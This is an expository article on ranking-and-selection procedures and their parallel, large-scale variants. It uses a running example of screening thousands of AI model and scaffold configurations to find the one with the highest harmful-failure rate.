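# Large-scale and parallel ranking and selection, and its use in screening AI configurations for risk

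## What is ranking and selection, and why do thousands of candidates change it?

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics for finding the best of a finite set of candidates when the only way to judge them is through noisy measurements. A ranking-and-selection procedure specifies how many times to measure each candidate and how to pick one at the end. Many procedures have a proven limit on the chance of picking wrongly.

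Ranking and selection began in the 1950s with studies of crops and drugs. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2021) recounts that researchers commonly tested whether several grains had the same average yield, or several treatments the same average benefit. When a test rejected equality, they naturally wanted to know which was best. Field trials and clinical trials took a long time, so statisticians designed procedures that collected data in a few large batches. From the 1990s, much of the work moved to computer simulation, for problems such as where to put buffer space on a production line or how to dispatch ambulances. A simulated measurement takes from a fraction of a second to a few minutes, and the experimenter can look at each result before deciding what to measure next.

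The same problem arises in testing AI systems. Suppose a safety team has 6 models, 20 scaffolds (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps) and 50 prompts. These make 6 × 20 × 50 = 6,000 configurations. Each configuration has an unknown failure rate, the share of attempts at a task in which it does something harmful, such as deleting unrelated files. The team wants to find the configuration with the highest failure rate. In ranking and selection, this is the "best" candidate because it has the largest mean.

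A run is one noisy measurement of a candidate. Here it is one attempt at the task, scored 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. (The literature also calls a run a replication or observation, and a candidate a system, alternative or arm.) A candidate's mean is the average score it would show over endlessly many runs, which for scores of 0 and 1 is its failure rate p. The variance measures how widely single runs scatter around the mean. For these scores it equals p(1 − p), or 0.09 at a failure rate of 10%, so an average over 100 runs has a typical error of 3 percentage points. With 6,000 candidates, the highest average can be much further off. If every candidate failed exactly 10% of the time, the highest average would still almost certainly exceed 20% by chance alone.

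### What a procedure can promise

No ordinary procedure can guarantee, say, a 95% chance of selecting the best candidate whatever the true means are. If two configurations have identical failure rates, the procedure must still select one, so at least one of them has a 50% or lower chance of selection. If that configuration's failure rate were slightly higher, it would be the best, but its chance of selection would still be near 50%, because that chance normally changes smoothly with the means. Hong and colleagues make this argument in terms of hypothesis tests.

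Robert Bechhofer's 1954 procedure, probably the first in the field, compromises by having the user choose δ, the smallest difference in means worth detecting. Its guarantee applies only to differences of at least δ. Smaller differences form the indifference zone. Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) built a procedure that works without δ, but it takes longer the closer the top two candidates' means are, with no upper limit on its running time.

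Two promises are common. In both, k is the number of candidates and α the error rate that the user accepts, often 5%.

- Probability of correct selection: the procedure picks the true best with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the best leads the second best by at least δ.
- Probability of good selection: the procedure picks a candidate whose mean lies within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the true means are.

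Suppose δ is 2 percentage points and the three most failure-prone configurations fail 10%, 8.2% and 7.8% of the time. The leader is only 1.8 points ahead, so a guarantee of correct selection does not apply. A guarantee of good selection still does, and the first two configurations count as good but the third does not. A procedure that guarantees good selection also guarantees correct selection, because when the best candidate leads by more than δ, it is the only good one. The converse is false, and Hong and colleagues point to published counterexamples. In this example, if the 8.2% configuration happens to eliminate the leader early, the 7.8% configuration trails the best remaining one by only 0.4 points and has a fair chance of being selected.

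This matters more as k grows, because large sets tend to contain many candidates that are close to the best. In *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) used a test problem with 1,016,127 ways of setting up a three-station production line. Of these, 97 were within 0.1 of the best throughput and 866 were within 1. Reversing the order of the stations leaves the expected throughput unchanged, so there could even be a tie for first place. A grid of AI configurations may well have many close candidates too, since a scaffold that causes one model to misbehave will probably do so under many slightly different prompts.

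Procedures also differ in what the user fixes in advance. A fixed-precision procedure runs until it can guarantee a stated error rate, however many runs that takes. A fixed-budget procedure aims to make the best use of a set number of runs. Once those runs are finished, the user can pick the candidate with the highest average, so the problem is how to divide the runs among the candidates. Fixed-budget procedures usually offer no bound on the error, only a guarantee that the choice converges to the true best as the budget grows without limit. A safety team that must certify a result to a regulator would lean towards a fixed-precision procedure, while a team with a deadline and money for 300,000 runs would lean towards a fixed-budget one.

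### Two classical designs

Bechhofer's procedure is the simplest fixed-precision design, and the later ones build on it. It assumes that all candidates share one known variance σ². The difference between two averages of n runs then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For a true gap of δ to stand out from this noise by a factor h, the user needs δ = hσ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n = 2h²σ²/δ².

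The constant h depends on α and k. For two candidates and α = 5%, h is 1.645, so two configurations that fail about 10% of the time need 195 runs each if δ is 5 percentage points. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs.

In practice nobody knows the variances beforehand, and they differ between candidates. Rinott (1978), in *On Two-Stage Selection Procedures and Related Probability-Inequalities*, dealt with this by splitting the work into two stages. The first stage takes the same small number of runs, n₀, from every candidate and uses them to estimate each candidate's variance, Sᵢ². The second stage brings candidate i up to a total of

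Nᵢ = h²Sᵢ²/δ²

runs, rounded up, or leaves it at n₀ if that is already enough. (Rinott's h is a somewhat different constant from Bechhofer's, because it has to allow for error in the estimated variances.) The user then picks the candidate with the highest overall average.

Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, works through an example with four designs of a failure-resistant system, where each run gives a time to failure. With n₀ = 50, α = 5% and δ = 1,000 time units, the rule assigned between 625 and 1,244 runs per design, with the most going to the design with the largest variance. Design 2 had the highest average, 9,755, followed by design 1 with 9,411. With 95% confidence, the true mean of design 2 is within 1,000 units of the best. If the best and second-best true means differ by at least 1,000 units, design 2 is the best, with the same confidence. The experiment was set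 up to detect differences of at least 1,000 units, and the observed gap was only 344, so it does not settle whether design 1 or design 2 lasts longer.

Rinott's rule computes each candidate's sample size without using data from the others, so the procedure is easy to spread over many processors. But it wastes runs, because even if the first stage shows that a candidate is hopeless, the procedure uses those results only to estimate a variance and still runs the full second stage. The constant h is also set for the least favourable case, in which every other candidate is exactly δ worse than the best, and real sets of candidates rarely look like that.

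Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson published the standard remedy in 2001, a fully sequential procedure that compares all surviving candidates after every round of runs and permanently drops the losers. Edward Paulson had proposed the idea in 1964 for equal variances. Fan and colleagues call the 2001 paper the major milestone in adapting Paulson's idea to computer simulation.

The Kim–Nelson procedure also begins with n₀ runs of every candidate. For each pair i and j it estimates the variance of the difference between their scores, Sᵢⱼ². After r runs of each survivor, it compares their total scores. Candidate i drops out if its total is behind that of some survivor j by more than

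cSᵢⱼ²/(2δ) − δr/2,

or by any amount at all once this expression has fallen to zero. The constant is c = (n₀ − 1)[(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1]. If more than one candidate survives, each survivor gets one more run and the comparison starts again.

The rule can be drawn as a graph, with the number of runs on the horizontal axis and the difference between the two totals on the vertical axis. The permitted lead, drawn above and below zero, forms a triangle that is wide at first, because early leads are mostly luck, and narrows to a point on the right. As Hong and Nelson (2005) describe, i beats j if the running difference leaves the triangle through the top, and j beats i if it leaves through the bottom.

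In the earlier example, two configurations each fail about 10% of the time, with δ at 5 points, n₀ = 100 and a variance of 0.18 for the difference. After 100 runs each, a configuration drops out if it has at least 6 fewer failures than the other. That threshold falls to 4 after 200 runs and to 1 after 300. The triangle closes at about 340 runs, well above the 195 runs of Bechhofer's rule, so the sequential procedure can take more runs on a close pair. It saves runs on pairs that are far apart. Two configurations whose failure rates differ by ten points will often separate at the first comparison or soon after it, while Bechhofer's and Rinott's rules don't reduce the number of runs when one configuration is clearly behind.

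Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005), in *Statistical Selection of the Best System*, give the same two reasons for preferring the sequential design. It adds runs one at a time, where Rinott's procedure may take large groups, and it discards inferior candidates before the end. The advantage should grow with k. Luo, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Fully Sequential Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking-and-Selection Problems in Parallel Computing Environments*, observe that the share of clearly inferior candidates often rises as the set grows. They would still use a staged procedure such as Rinott's when there are at least as many processors as candidates, because it needs little communication. Following their advice with 6,000 configurations and a few dozen processors would mean using elimination.

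### The same problem in the bandit literature

Machine-learning researchers study this problem as best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. In the usual bandit problem, the gambler tries to earn as much as possible while learning which machine pays best. In best-arm identification, the gambler's only goal is to identify the best machine at the end, which is also the goal of ranking and selection. Hong and colleagues trace both literatures to the early papers of Bechhofer and Paulson. Machine-learning researchers use the term "probably approximately correct" selection for what ranking-and-selection researchers call good selection.

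Research on best-arm identification usually assumes that outcomes are bounded or that their variances have a known upper limit, whereas ranking and selection usually assumes that outcomes are normally distributed with unknown variances. Ni and colleagues add that best-arm algorithms almost always do one run at a time, which makes them a poor fit for a machine with a thousand processors.

The bandit assumption suits failure rates better, because a score of 0 or 1 is bounded and its variance is at most 1/4. To use a normal-theory procedure, the team would have to average runs in batches and treat each average as one measurement. Goldsman and colleagues report that moderate departures from normality do little harm, but that dependence between a candidate's runs is much more damaging. Ni and colleagues recommend batches of at least 30 runs for their own procedure when the output is not normal.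 That is probably enough for a configuration that fails 30% of the time. At a failure rate of 1%, however, about three in four batches would contain no failures, so the batch averages would be far from normally distributed.

### From twenty candidates to a million

For decades these procedures were used on small problems. Luo and colleagues, citing a 2006 survey by Kim and Nelson, say Rinott's procedure is typically used for fewer than 20 candidates and the Kim–Nelson procedure is useful for fewer than 500. A 2001 procedure designed for large problems, which screened out weak candidates before a Rinott stage, had 500 candidates in its largest published test. These figures reflect practice and expert judgement. The formulas hold for any number of candidates, but computing time limited how many could be compared.

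Practical problems outgrew these limits because each added component multiplies the number of candidates. Hong and colleagues give the example of a scheduling problem with three components and 50 options for each, which makes 125,000 candidates. In the AI grid, adding one parameter with ten settings would likewise turn 6,000 configurations into 60,000. Analysts traditionally used search algorithms for such problems, which evaluate promising candidates first. Many of these algorithms guarantee the best answer only as computing effort goes to infinity, so users, who have to stop sooner, often have no statistical guarantee on what they have found.

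Parallel computing made larger problems feasible. Luo and colleagues solved a practical problem with more than 20,000 candidates on a server with 48 processor cores, using a sequential procedure whose guarantee holds in the limit as δ shrinks to zero. Ni and colleagues (journal version, 2017) then used a procedure with a good-selection guarantee to solve the 1,016,127-candidate production-line problem in 260 seconds on 1,024 cores.

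The second result took about 320 million runs, which was possible because each run was so short. In a further test on the same problem, a run used about a third of a millisecond of processor time. An AI agent may need minutes to work through a task. At one minute a run, 320 million runs would keep 1,024 processors busy for about seven months, so the record sizes in this literature are by themselves a poor guide to how many AI configurations a team could screen.

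Extra processors were also not enough to carry the classical designs to this scale. With few candidates, nearly all the time goes into the runs themselves, and users can ignore the rest. With thousands, three things break:

- The number of runs per candidate rises with k, because the same 5% error must now cover thousands of rivals, any of which might beat the best by luck.
- The number of comparisons explodes, since checking all pairs among 6,000 configurations means 17,997,000 comparisons after every round.
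- Processors become hard to coordinate, because runs finish at different times and the processor that collects the results and issues new work can become a bottleneck for all the others.

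## How fast does the number of runs grow with the number of candidates?

If the user knows the variances, the number of runs per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Screening a thousand times as many candidates then takes less than twice as many runs for each one. The growth is faster if the user has to estimate the variances from a few early runs. Both growth rates are for the worst case, in which every other candidate is exactly δ worse than the best.

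### Splitting the error among the comparisons

To be selected, the best of k candidates has to survive against each of the k − 1 others. *Knockout-Tournament Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (Zhong and Hong, 2022) describes how both staged and sequential procedures use Bonferroni's inequality to limit the chance that it is eliminated. By this inequality, the chance that at least one rival eliminates the best candidate is at most the sum of the chances for each rival. If each rival's chance is at most α/(k − 1), the sum is at most α. With two candidates and α = 5%, the only comparison may go wrong one time in 20. With 6,000 configurations and the same α, each of the 5,999 comparisons that involve the best one may go wrong only about once in 120,000.

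Adding up the chances of error is cautious, but a more exact calculation gains very little. Zhong and Hong note that if the results were independent, each comparison could have an error probability of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(k − 1)). At α = 5% and large k, this is less than 3% larger than α/(k − 1).

To find how many runs the smaller error requires, suppose that all candidates have the same known variance σ², and compare the best with a rival exactly δ behind it. After r runs of each, the best leads in total score by δr on average, and the variance of this lead is 2σ²r. In the Kim–Nelson procedure, the rival wins if the lead drops below −(A − δr/2), where A is the height of the triangle above zero at the start. Let a = δA/(2σ²). If we treat the lead as a continuous random path and extend the lower edge of the triangle forever, the lead would cross that edge with probability e^(−a). Half of those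 crossings would come after the lead had left through the top of the triangle, when the best had already won, so the rival wins with probability ½e^(−a). The procedure takes this result from a 1974 lemma by Václav Fabian.

Setting ½e^(−a) equal to α/(k − 1) gives

a = log((k − 1)/(2α)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The triangle closes when A = δr/2. Since A = 2aσ²/δ, this happens at

r = 4aσ²/δ².

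Luo and colleagues use a more general form of this cap on runs per candidate, 2a(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)/δ², for two candidates with different variances.

At α = 5%, a is 9.2 for a thousand candidates, 11.5 for ten thousand and 16.1 for a million. Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore multiplies the cap by 1.75 and the worst-case total by 1,750. Every tenfold increase in k adds 2.3 to a, because the chance of an error falls exponentially with the number of runs, so a fixed number of extra runs makes an error in each comparison ten times less likely.

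For the 6,000 configurations, with failure rates near 10% (so σ² = 0.09) and δ at 5 percentage points, the cap is about 1,580 runs per configuration, compared with about 330 if there were only two. The total is 9.5 million runs in the worst case. The increase is similar under Bechhofer's one-stage rule, where going from two candidates to 6,000 raises h from 1.645 to about 3.86 and the number of runs per candidate from 195 to about 1,070.

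Any rule that gives every candidate the same number of runs must give each one more runs as the number of candidates, k, grows. If the best candidate's k − 1 rivals have equal means, the highest of their averages after n runs each exceeds their true mean by roughly σ√(2 log k/n). The best candidate's lead of δ has to be larger than that, so n must grow with log k.

### The price of estimating the variances

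When the user must estimate the variances from the first n₀ runs, the Kim–Nelson procedure replaces 2a with the constant c given earlier (usually written h² in papers). The cap for a pair of candidates becomes cSᵢⱼ²/δ². With equal variances, the estimate Sᵢⱼ² is about 2σ², so c is directly comparable with 2a.

| First sample n₀ | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 107 | 314 |
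| 16 | 36 | 55 | 114 |
| 50 | 22 | 29 | 46 |
| 100 | 20 | 26 | 38 |
| Variances known (2a) | 18 | 23 | 32 |

With 16 first runs, estimation doubles the cap at a thousand candidates and multiplies it by 3.5 at a million. Zhong and Hong point out that the cap now grows on the order of k^(2/(n₀ − 1)), a power of k, instead of with log k as before.

Some of the variance estimates will be far too low. If outcomes are normally distributed and n₀ is 16, an estimated variance is less than half its true value about 6% of the time. That would happen in about 350 of the 5,999 comparisons involving the best configuration, or in about eight if n₀ were 50. An estimate that is too low makes the triangle too narrow, and a short run of bad luck can then eliminate the best configuration. Nobody can tell which estimates are too low, so the procedure has to widen all the triangles.

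The formula for c follows from the same reasoning. For a given pair, the a that the procedure really achieves is c/2 times the ratio of the estimated to the true variance. Averaging ½e^(−a) over all the values that this ratio can take gives

½(1 + c/(n₀ − 1))^(−(n₀ − 1)/2).

Setting this equal to α/(k − 1) and solving for c gives the procedure's formula. The error is now a power function instead of an exponential, and the exponent depends on the size of the first sample, n₀. When n₀ is small, the error falls slowly as c rises, so c must be very large to reduce the error to one in 120,000.

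Rinott's procedure has the same weakness, since Zhong and Hong prove an upper limit of a similar form for its constant. Luo and colleagues give an example in which one processor can handle 500 candidates with Rinott's procedure in the time available. If the number of runs per candidate stayed the same, 100 processors could handle 50,000. With 16 first runs for each candidate, Luo and colleagues put the number at 30,000 or more, which they consider a moderate loss.

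A larger first sample would help, but every candidate has to take it, including those far from the best. In the example with 6,000 configurations, raising n₀ from 16 to 50 lowers the cap from about 3,600 runs to 2,000 but adds 204,000 runs at the start. The extra runs are worthwhile if many configurations are close to the best and would otherwise run for a long time, but mostly wasted if 16 runs are enough to rule out nearly all of them. Ni and colleagues used 50 first runs in their main comparison. They show that the constant in their screening rule grows as k^(1/(n₀ − 1)), so with 50 first runs it increases by only 15% when k grows a thousandfold. They therefore expect the total number of runs to grow roughly in proportion to k.

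When failures are scored 0 or 1, the variance is at most 1/4. A team could also return to logarithmic growth by using this maximum in place of an estimate. But at a failure rate of 10%, the maximum is nearly three times the true variance, so the cap rises by the same factor.

### The slowest growth possible

Zhong and Hong examined whether a better procedure could avoid the increase in runs per candidate. They first proved that the expected total number of runs must grow at least in proportion to k for any procedure that selects the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α. The proof does not require an indifference zone and applies to any fixed α between 0 and 1 − 1/k, the range that Hong and colleagues give for such guarantees. With a larger α, the guaranteed probability would be no higher than that of picking one of the k candidates at random.

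The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- If the procedure stops and selects a candidate that has had no runs, it picks at random among all such candidates, with equal chances.
- If the procedure gives the next run to a candidate that has had none, it again picks at random among all such candidates.

In other words, the results so far give no information about candidates that have not yet had a run. This excludes procedures that share information between candidates, for example by using a scaffold's failures with one model to predict its failures with another.

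The idea of the proof is that a procedure can hardly find the best candidate without running it at least once. Suppose, for contradiction, that the expected total were below (1 − α)²k/8, which at α = 5% is about 0.11k. There are then three ways to end up with the best candidate:

- The procedure may happen to use many more runs than expected. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, the chance of using at least 0.2375k runs is below 47.5%.
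- The procedure may use fewer than 0.2375k runs and happen to include the best candidate among those it tries. Since it tries new candidates at random, the chance is at most 23.75%.
- The procedure may never run the best candidate and select it blindly. More than three quarters of the candidates have then had no runs, so the chance is at most 1/(0.7625k), which is below 23.75% once k is at least 6.

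These chances add up to less than 95%, which contradicts the guarantee.

The bound describes how fast the number of runs grows, but its constant is far too small to use for planning. For 6,000 configurations, the bound gives a minimum of only about 680 runs, or one for every nine configurations. It does not include σ or δ because the proof does not account for noise, so it would hold even if a single run revealed a candidate's exact mean.

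Zhong and Hong call a procedure rate-optimal if it guarantees correct selection and its expected total number of runs grows no faster than in proportion to k, the number of candidates. Most well-known procedures, including Kim–Nelson, miss this standard because their total is in the order of k log k, according to Li, Fan and Hong (2023) in *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*. The Kim–Nelson rate assumes known variances, and the total grows even faster with estimated variances and a fixed first sample. Many fixed-budget procedures also need a budget in the order of k log k to keep their chance of a correct selection from vanishing as k grows, according to *Solving Large-Scale Fixed-Budget Ranking and Selection Problems*. Knockout tournaments, in which the best candidate faces only a few opponents, reach the optimal rate, as do some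 greedy rules, which keep running whichever candidate has the highest average so far.

A procedure with a better growth rate needs fewer runs only when k is large enough. Zhong and Hong compared a tournament with the Kim–Nelson procedure on candidates with a known common variance, with every other candidate exactly δ worse than the best. Kim–Nelson needed fewer total runs for up to 10,000 candidates, and the tournament needed fewer at 100,000 or more. For a grid of 6,000 configurations, rate-optimality alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer one procedure to another.

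### Why real problems cost less than the worst case

The cap applies to candidates that are hard to separate. A candidate that is further behind leaves the triangle much earlier. If its true mean is Δ below that of the best, the best candidate's lead grows by Δ per run on average, while the lead required for elimination shrinks by δ/2 per run. Ignoring chance swings, the two meet after

(4aσ²/δ²)/(1 + 2Δ/δ)

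runs. A candidate that is δ behind needs about a third of the cap, and one that is 10δ behind needs about a twentieth. The factor a is still there, so each elimination becomes more expensive as k grows, but for most candidates it multiplies a much smaller number. No candidate can take fewer than n₀ runs, however bad it is.

Ni and colleagues' experiments with the production-line problem show how much this matters. They compared their own procedure, which screens candidates repeatedly, with a simpler version that screens only once and then applies Rinott's rule to the survivors. Dividing their totals by the number of candidates gives these figures:

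| Candidates | Number within 0.1 of the best | Runs per candidate at δ = 0.1: repeated screening | Runs per candidate at δ = 0.1: single screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 21 | 180 | 150 |
| 57,624 | 43 | 170 | 400 |
| 1,016,127 | 97 | 310 | 1,900 |

As the number of candidates grew by a factor of 313, the number of runs per candidate rose less than twofold with repeated screening and more than twelvefold with a single screening. Part of the increase is probably not due to the number of candidates, since the best throughput was also higher in the larger problems (41.66 against 5.78) and the noise may have risen with it. Each figure comes from only one execution of the procedure, although Ni and colleagues report that results varied little across repeated executions on smaller problems.

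Changing δ gives a cleaner test because the candidates stay the same. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the worst-case number of runs by 100. With repeated screening, the actual number rose by a factor of about 4 for 3,249 candidates and 13 for 57,624. With a single screening, it rose by factors of 27 and 70. Repeated screening could remove most candidates at either setting because they were so far behind, and only the close ones needed the additional runs.

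The number of runs a large problem needs therefore depends heavily on how many candidates are close to the best. In the production-line problem, the number of near-best candidates grew slowly, from 21 to 97. But Li and colleagues point out that it can grow in proportion to k if the candidates come from dividing a fixed range into ever finer steps. Similarly, in a grid of AI configurations, adding 450 slight rewordings of the original 50 prompts would probably multiply the near-best configurations along with all the others, while adding unrelated scaffolds might produce hardly any new near-best ones.

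Suppose that the worst of the 6,000 configurations fails 35% of the time, that 100 others fail almost as often, and that the rest fail 10% of the time. With δ at 5 points and known variances, a configuration that fails 10% of the time drops out after about 250 runs, while one of the 100 close to the worst may need up to about 4,000. The total is then at most about 1.9 million runs. If 1,000 configurations were close to the worst, the total could reach 5.2 million, even with the same 6,000 candidates.

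## What goes wrong when parallel runs finish out of order?

The Kim–Nelson procedure compares the remaining candidates only when all of them have had the same number of runs. This is easy on one processor, because each run ends before the next starts. On many processors, runs that start in a fixed order finish in a random order, and a procedure that uses results as they arrive can lose its guarantee. Luo and colleagues explained why in 2015 and proposed either putting the results back in their starting order or using them as they arrive and accepting a weaker guarantee.

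Luo and colleagues compare the runs to customers waiting in a queue. The queue starts with one run of each candidate, from 1 to k, followed by a second run of each, and so on. One processor, the master, manages the queue and compares the results. When it eliminates a candidate, it removes that candidate's remaining runs from the queue. The other m processors, the workers, carry out the runs, each taking the next one from the front of the queue whenever it finishes. A single worker would finish the runs in queue order, but when there are several workers, a quick run can finish before a slow one that started earlier.

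At any moment, then, some candidates have more results than others. If three candidates have 30, 40 and 20 results, the master could compare them on 20 results each, but 30 results would go unused. An elimination rule that Jeff Hong published in 2006 allows for unequal numbers. Luo and Hong (2011), in *Large-Scale Ranking and Selection Using Cloud Computing*, built a procedure on that rule for networks where processors differ in speed and messages get lost. They stated the usual guarantee and referred readers to Hong's paper for the proof. But that proof treats the numbers of runs as fixed in advance, while on parallel workers they are random and can depend on the results themselves.

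### Quick runs arrive first

Finishing order does more harm when a run's result is related to its duration. Philip Heidelberger analysed this problem in 1988, and Luo and colleagues use his example. All m workers run the same candidate, and the result of each run is the time it took. Durations follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The first result to arrive is the shortest of m runs, so its expected value is μ/m. With 48 workers, that is about 2% of the true mean.

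Later results are less biased. On average, a time of μ/m passes between one finish and the next, and each finish is equally likely to come from any of the workers. The run that finishes l-th was certainly in progress during the last of these gaps. It was also in progress during the gap before, unless its worker had only just finished another run, so the probability is 1 − 1/m. For the gap before that, the probability is (1 − 1/m)², and so on back to the start. Adding up the gaps gives an expected result of

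μ[1 − (1 − 1/m)^l].

The average of the first n results therefore has the expected value

E[mean of first n] = μ{1 − ((m − 1)/n)[1 − (1 − 1/m)^n]}.

With 48 workers, the expected mean of the first 10 finished runs is 11% of the true mean. It rises to 59% for the first 100 runs and 95% for the first 1,000. When the number of finished runs, n, is much larger than the number of workers, m, the relative shortfall is about (m − 1)/n, or roughly one divided by the number of runs per worker. Reducing it to 1% takes about 4,700 runs on 48 workers and about 102,000 on 1,024.

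Scores of 0 and 1 have the same problem if harmful attempts tend to be quicker or slower than harmless ones. *Renewal Bias in Parallel Simulations of Absorbing Processes* (2026) studies runs that end in one of two states, with exponential durations whose mean depends on the state. Suppose that many workers all run one configuration with a true failure rate of 10%, and that the team pools every result finished by a certain time. If one kind of attempt takes two minutes on average and the other takes ten, this model gives the following expected failure rates:

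| Time since the start | Failures take 2 minutes, other attempts 10 | Failures take 10 minutes, other attempts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First moments | 36% | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 17% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 11% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 10.1% | 9.9% |

Adding workers would produce more results but leave these percentages unchanged, because the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the running time. In a search for the riskiest configuration, an early comparison could therefore eliminate a configuration whose failures take a long time to develop.

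The bias is much smaller when the workers spread their runs across many candidates. With 6,000 configurations and 48 workers, at most 48 runs are in progress at once, so nearly every configuration has all its results in when the master makes a comparison. The risk is greater near the end, when few configurations remain. If ten are left, each has about five runs in progress at once, although by then it should also have hundreds of finished runs that dilute the bias.

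### Stopping at a deadline

A deadline causes a further bias because some runs are still unfinished at that point. Zhang and Chen (2017), in *Statistical Analysis of Simulation Output from Parallel Computing*, separate this effect from that of finishing order. Their example also treats each run's duration as its result, with durations exponentially distributed. If a single worker has time for five runs of average length, its average is 3.4% too low, because it can never include a run longer than the time limit. Pooling all the results from a very large number of workers with the same limit gives an average that is 20% too low, because workers that happen to get short runs finish more of them and so contribute more results.

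Averaging each worker's results first, and then averaging those averages, removes the extra weight. Glynn and Heidelberger (1991), in *Analysis of Parallel Replicated Simulations Under a Completion Time Constraint*, show that the bias of this estimate can shrink exponentially as the time limit grows. They remove the bias completely by letting any worker that has not finished a run by the deadline complete its first one. The user can also let every unfinished run finish and then pool all the results. The pooled average converges to the true mean as processors are added, but the wait grows with the logarithm of their number.

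Glynn and Heidelberger prove that if all work stops at the deadline, no formula can be relied on to give the right answer. If some runs would last longer than the deadline, changing only their results changes the true mean but not the data collected before the deadline, so no estimate can be right both before and after the change. Zhang and Chen get around this by assuming that a run's result rises with its duration in a known way, so an unfinished run's result must be at least a certain size. The assumption does not help with scores of 0 and 1.

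A safety team can avoid the problem by capping the length of each attempt, say at 30 minutes, and deciding beforehand how to score attempts that reach the cap. If the deadline is longer than the cap, the average of the workers' averages is then unbiased. But it measures only the failure rate within 30 minutes, so it doesn't count harm that takes longer to appear.

### Eliminations can change who gets the next run

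Parallel running can cause trouble even if each candidate's run time is fixed. Luo and colleagues give an example with three candidates and two workers. Candidate 1 takes two minutes per run, and candidates 2 and 3 take one minute each. While one worker runs candidate 1, the other runs candidates 2 and 3, so all three gain one result every two minutes. If the master eliminates candidate 2, the second worker goes straight to candidate 3 and finishes it after one minute, when candidate 1 is halfway through its run. At the next comparison, candidate 3 has one more result than candidate 1.

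The number of results for candidates 1 and 3 thus depends on whether candidate 2 has been eliminated, which depends on the scores of all three. Classical procedures do not allow for this. They rely on Charles Stein's 1945 theorem for normally distributed results, which implies that a procedure can use the variances in the first sample to decide how many runs to take without changing the distribution of the final averages. The theorem no longer applies once the averages influence the number of runs. This problem does not arise on one processor, because eliminating a candidate does not change the order of the survivors' results.

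### Vector filling: restoring the starting order

The first remedy, vector filling, makes the same comparisons that a single processor would have made. For the Kim–Nelson procedure it works as follows:

1. The master queues one run of every candidate, then a second run of each, and so on. It reserves a place in memory for each result.
2. The workers take runs from the front of the queue. Each result goes into its reserved place, whenever it arrives.
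3. Once the first n₀ results of every candidate are in, the master uses them to estimate the variance of the difference between each pair.
4. The master compares the survivors on their first r results each, beginning with r = n₀, and eliminates candidates by the usual Kim–Nelson rule.
5. If result r + 1 is already in for every survivor, the master raises r by one and compares again at once. Otherwise it waits, while the workers continue with later runs.

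The procedure holds a quick run's result until the results of earlier runs are in, so finishing early gives the run no advantage. The procedure therefore keeps the full Kim–Nelson guarantee for any δ, under the same assumptions. Ni and colleagues later applied the same principle to whole batches of runs.

The first problem is memory. Luo and colleagues report that vector filling sometimes used up all 4 GB of a personal computer's memory when they tried 10,000 candidates. They suggest storing running totals instead of individual results, which would help a great deal. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Speeding Up Paulson's Procedure for Large-Scale Problem Using Parallel Computing*, calculate that the variances of the pairwise differences alone would need more than 20 GB for 57,624 candidates.

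The other problem is waiting, which depends on how many candidates are left. Suppose an AI agent averages five minutes per attempt and the team has 48 workers. One round of 6,000 configurations takes more than ten hours, so an attempt that gets stuck for two hours causes little delay. With ten survivors, a round takes about one minute, and the same stuck attempt would hold up more than 100 comparisons. The workers would stay busy, but some of their runs would be on configurations that the master could already have eliminated.

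### Asymptotic parallel selection: using every finished run

The second remedy, asymptotic parallel selection, compares candidates on all the results that have arrived, even if some candidates have more than others. To set the time of each comparison, Luo and colleagues add a "phantom" candidate to the end of each round in the queue. Its run takes no time, so it finishes as soon as a worker reaches it, which signals to the master that the round has been handed out.

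When the phantom finishes for the r-th time, every survivor has started exactly r runs. At most m of these runs are still in progress, so each survivor has between r − m and r results. For each candidate, the master stores only the number of results, their sum, and the sum of their squares. It uses these to calculate the current average and variance. Unlike the Kim–Nelson procedure, it updates the variances throughout.

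For candidates i and j with Nᵢ and Nⱼ results, let

V = Sᵢ²/Nᵢ + Sⱼ²/Nⱼ,

where Sᵢ² and Sⱼ² are the current variance estimates. V is the estimated variance of the difference between the two averages. If both candidates have at least n₀ results, i drops out when its average is behind that of j by more than

aV/δ − δ/2,

or by any amount once this expression has fallen to zero. Here a is the constant for known variances, log((k − 1)/(2α)). If both candidates have the same number of results, the rule gives the same triangle as before.

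For 6,000 configurations at α = 5%, a is 11.0. If δ is 5 percentage points, and one configuration has failed in 30% of 400 attempts and another in 10% of 380, the permitted gap is about 14 points. The observed gap is 20 points, so the second configuration drops out. With half as many attempts and the same percentages, the permitted gap would be 31 points and both would stay.

The guarantee holds only in the limit. As δ shrinks to zero, the probability of selecting the best candidate is at least 1 − α, under these conditions:

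- The best candidate leads every other by at least δ.
- All runs are independent of one another and have finite variance. They need not be normally distributed.
- The first sample n₀ grows without limit as δ shrinks, but more slowly than 1/δ².

The theorem holds even if a run's duration is correlated with its result and the workers differ in speed. The number of runs needed to separate two close candidates grows in proportion to 1/δ², while the number of missing results never exceeds m, so the effect of the missing results vanishes as δ shrinks. The condition on n₀ ensures that even the first comparison uses many results, while the first sample becomes a negligible part of the total.

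The theorem gives no error rate for a team that has chosen δ = 5 points and n₀ = 50. It also doesn't show how small δ has to be for the guaranteed rate to be roughly right. That probably depends on the number of workers, since more results can be missing at each comparison when there are more workers.

### How the two remedies performed

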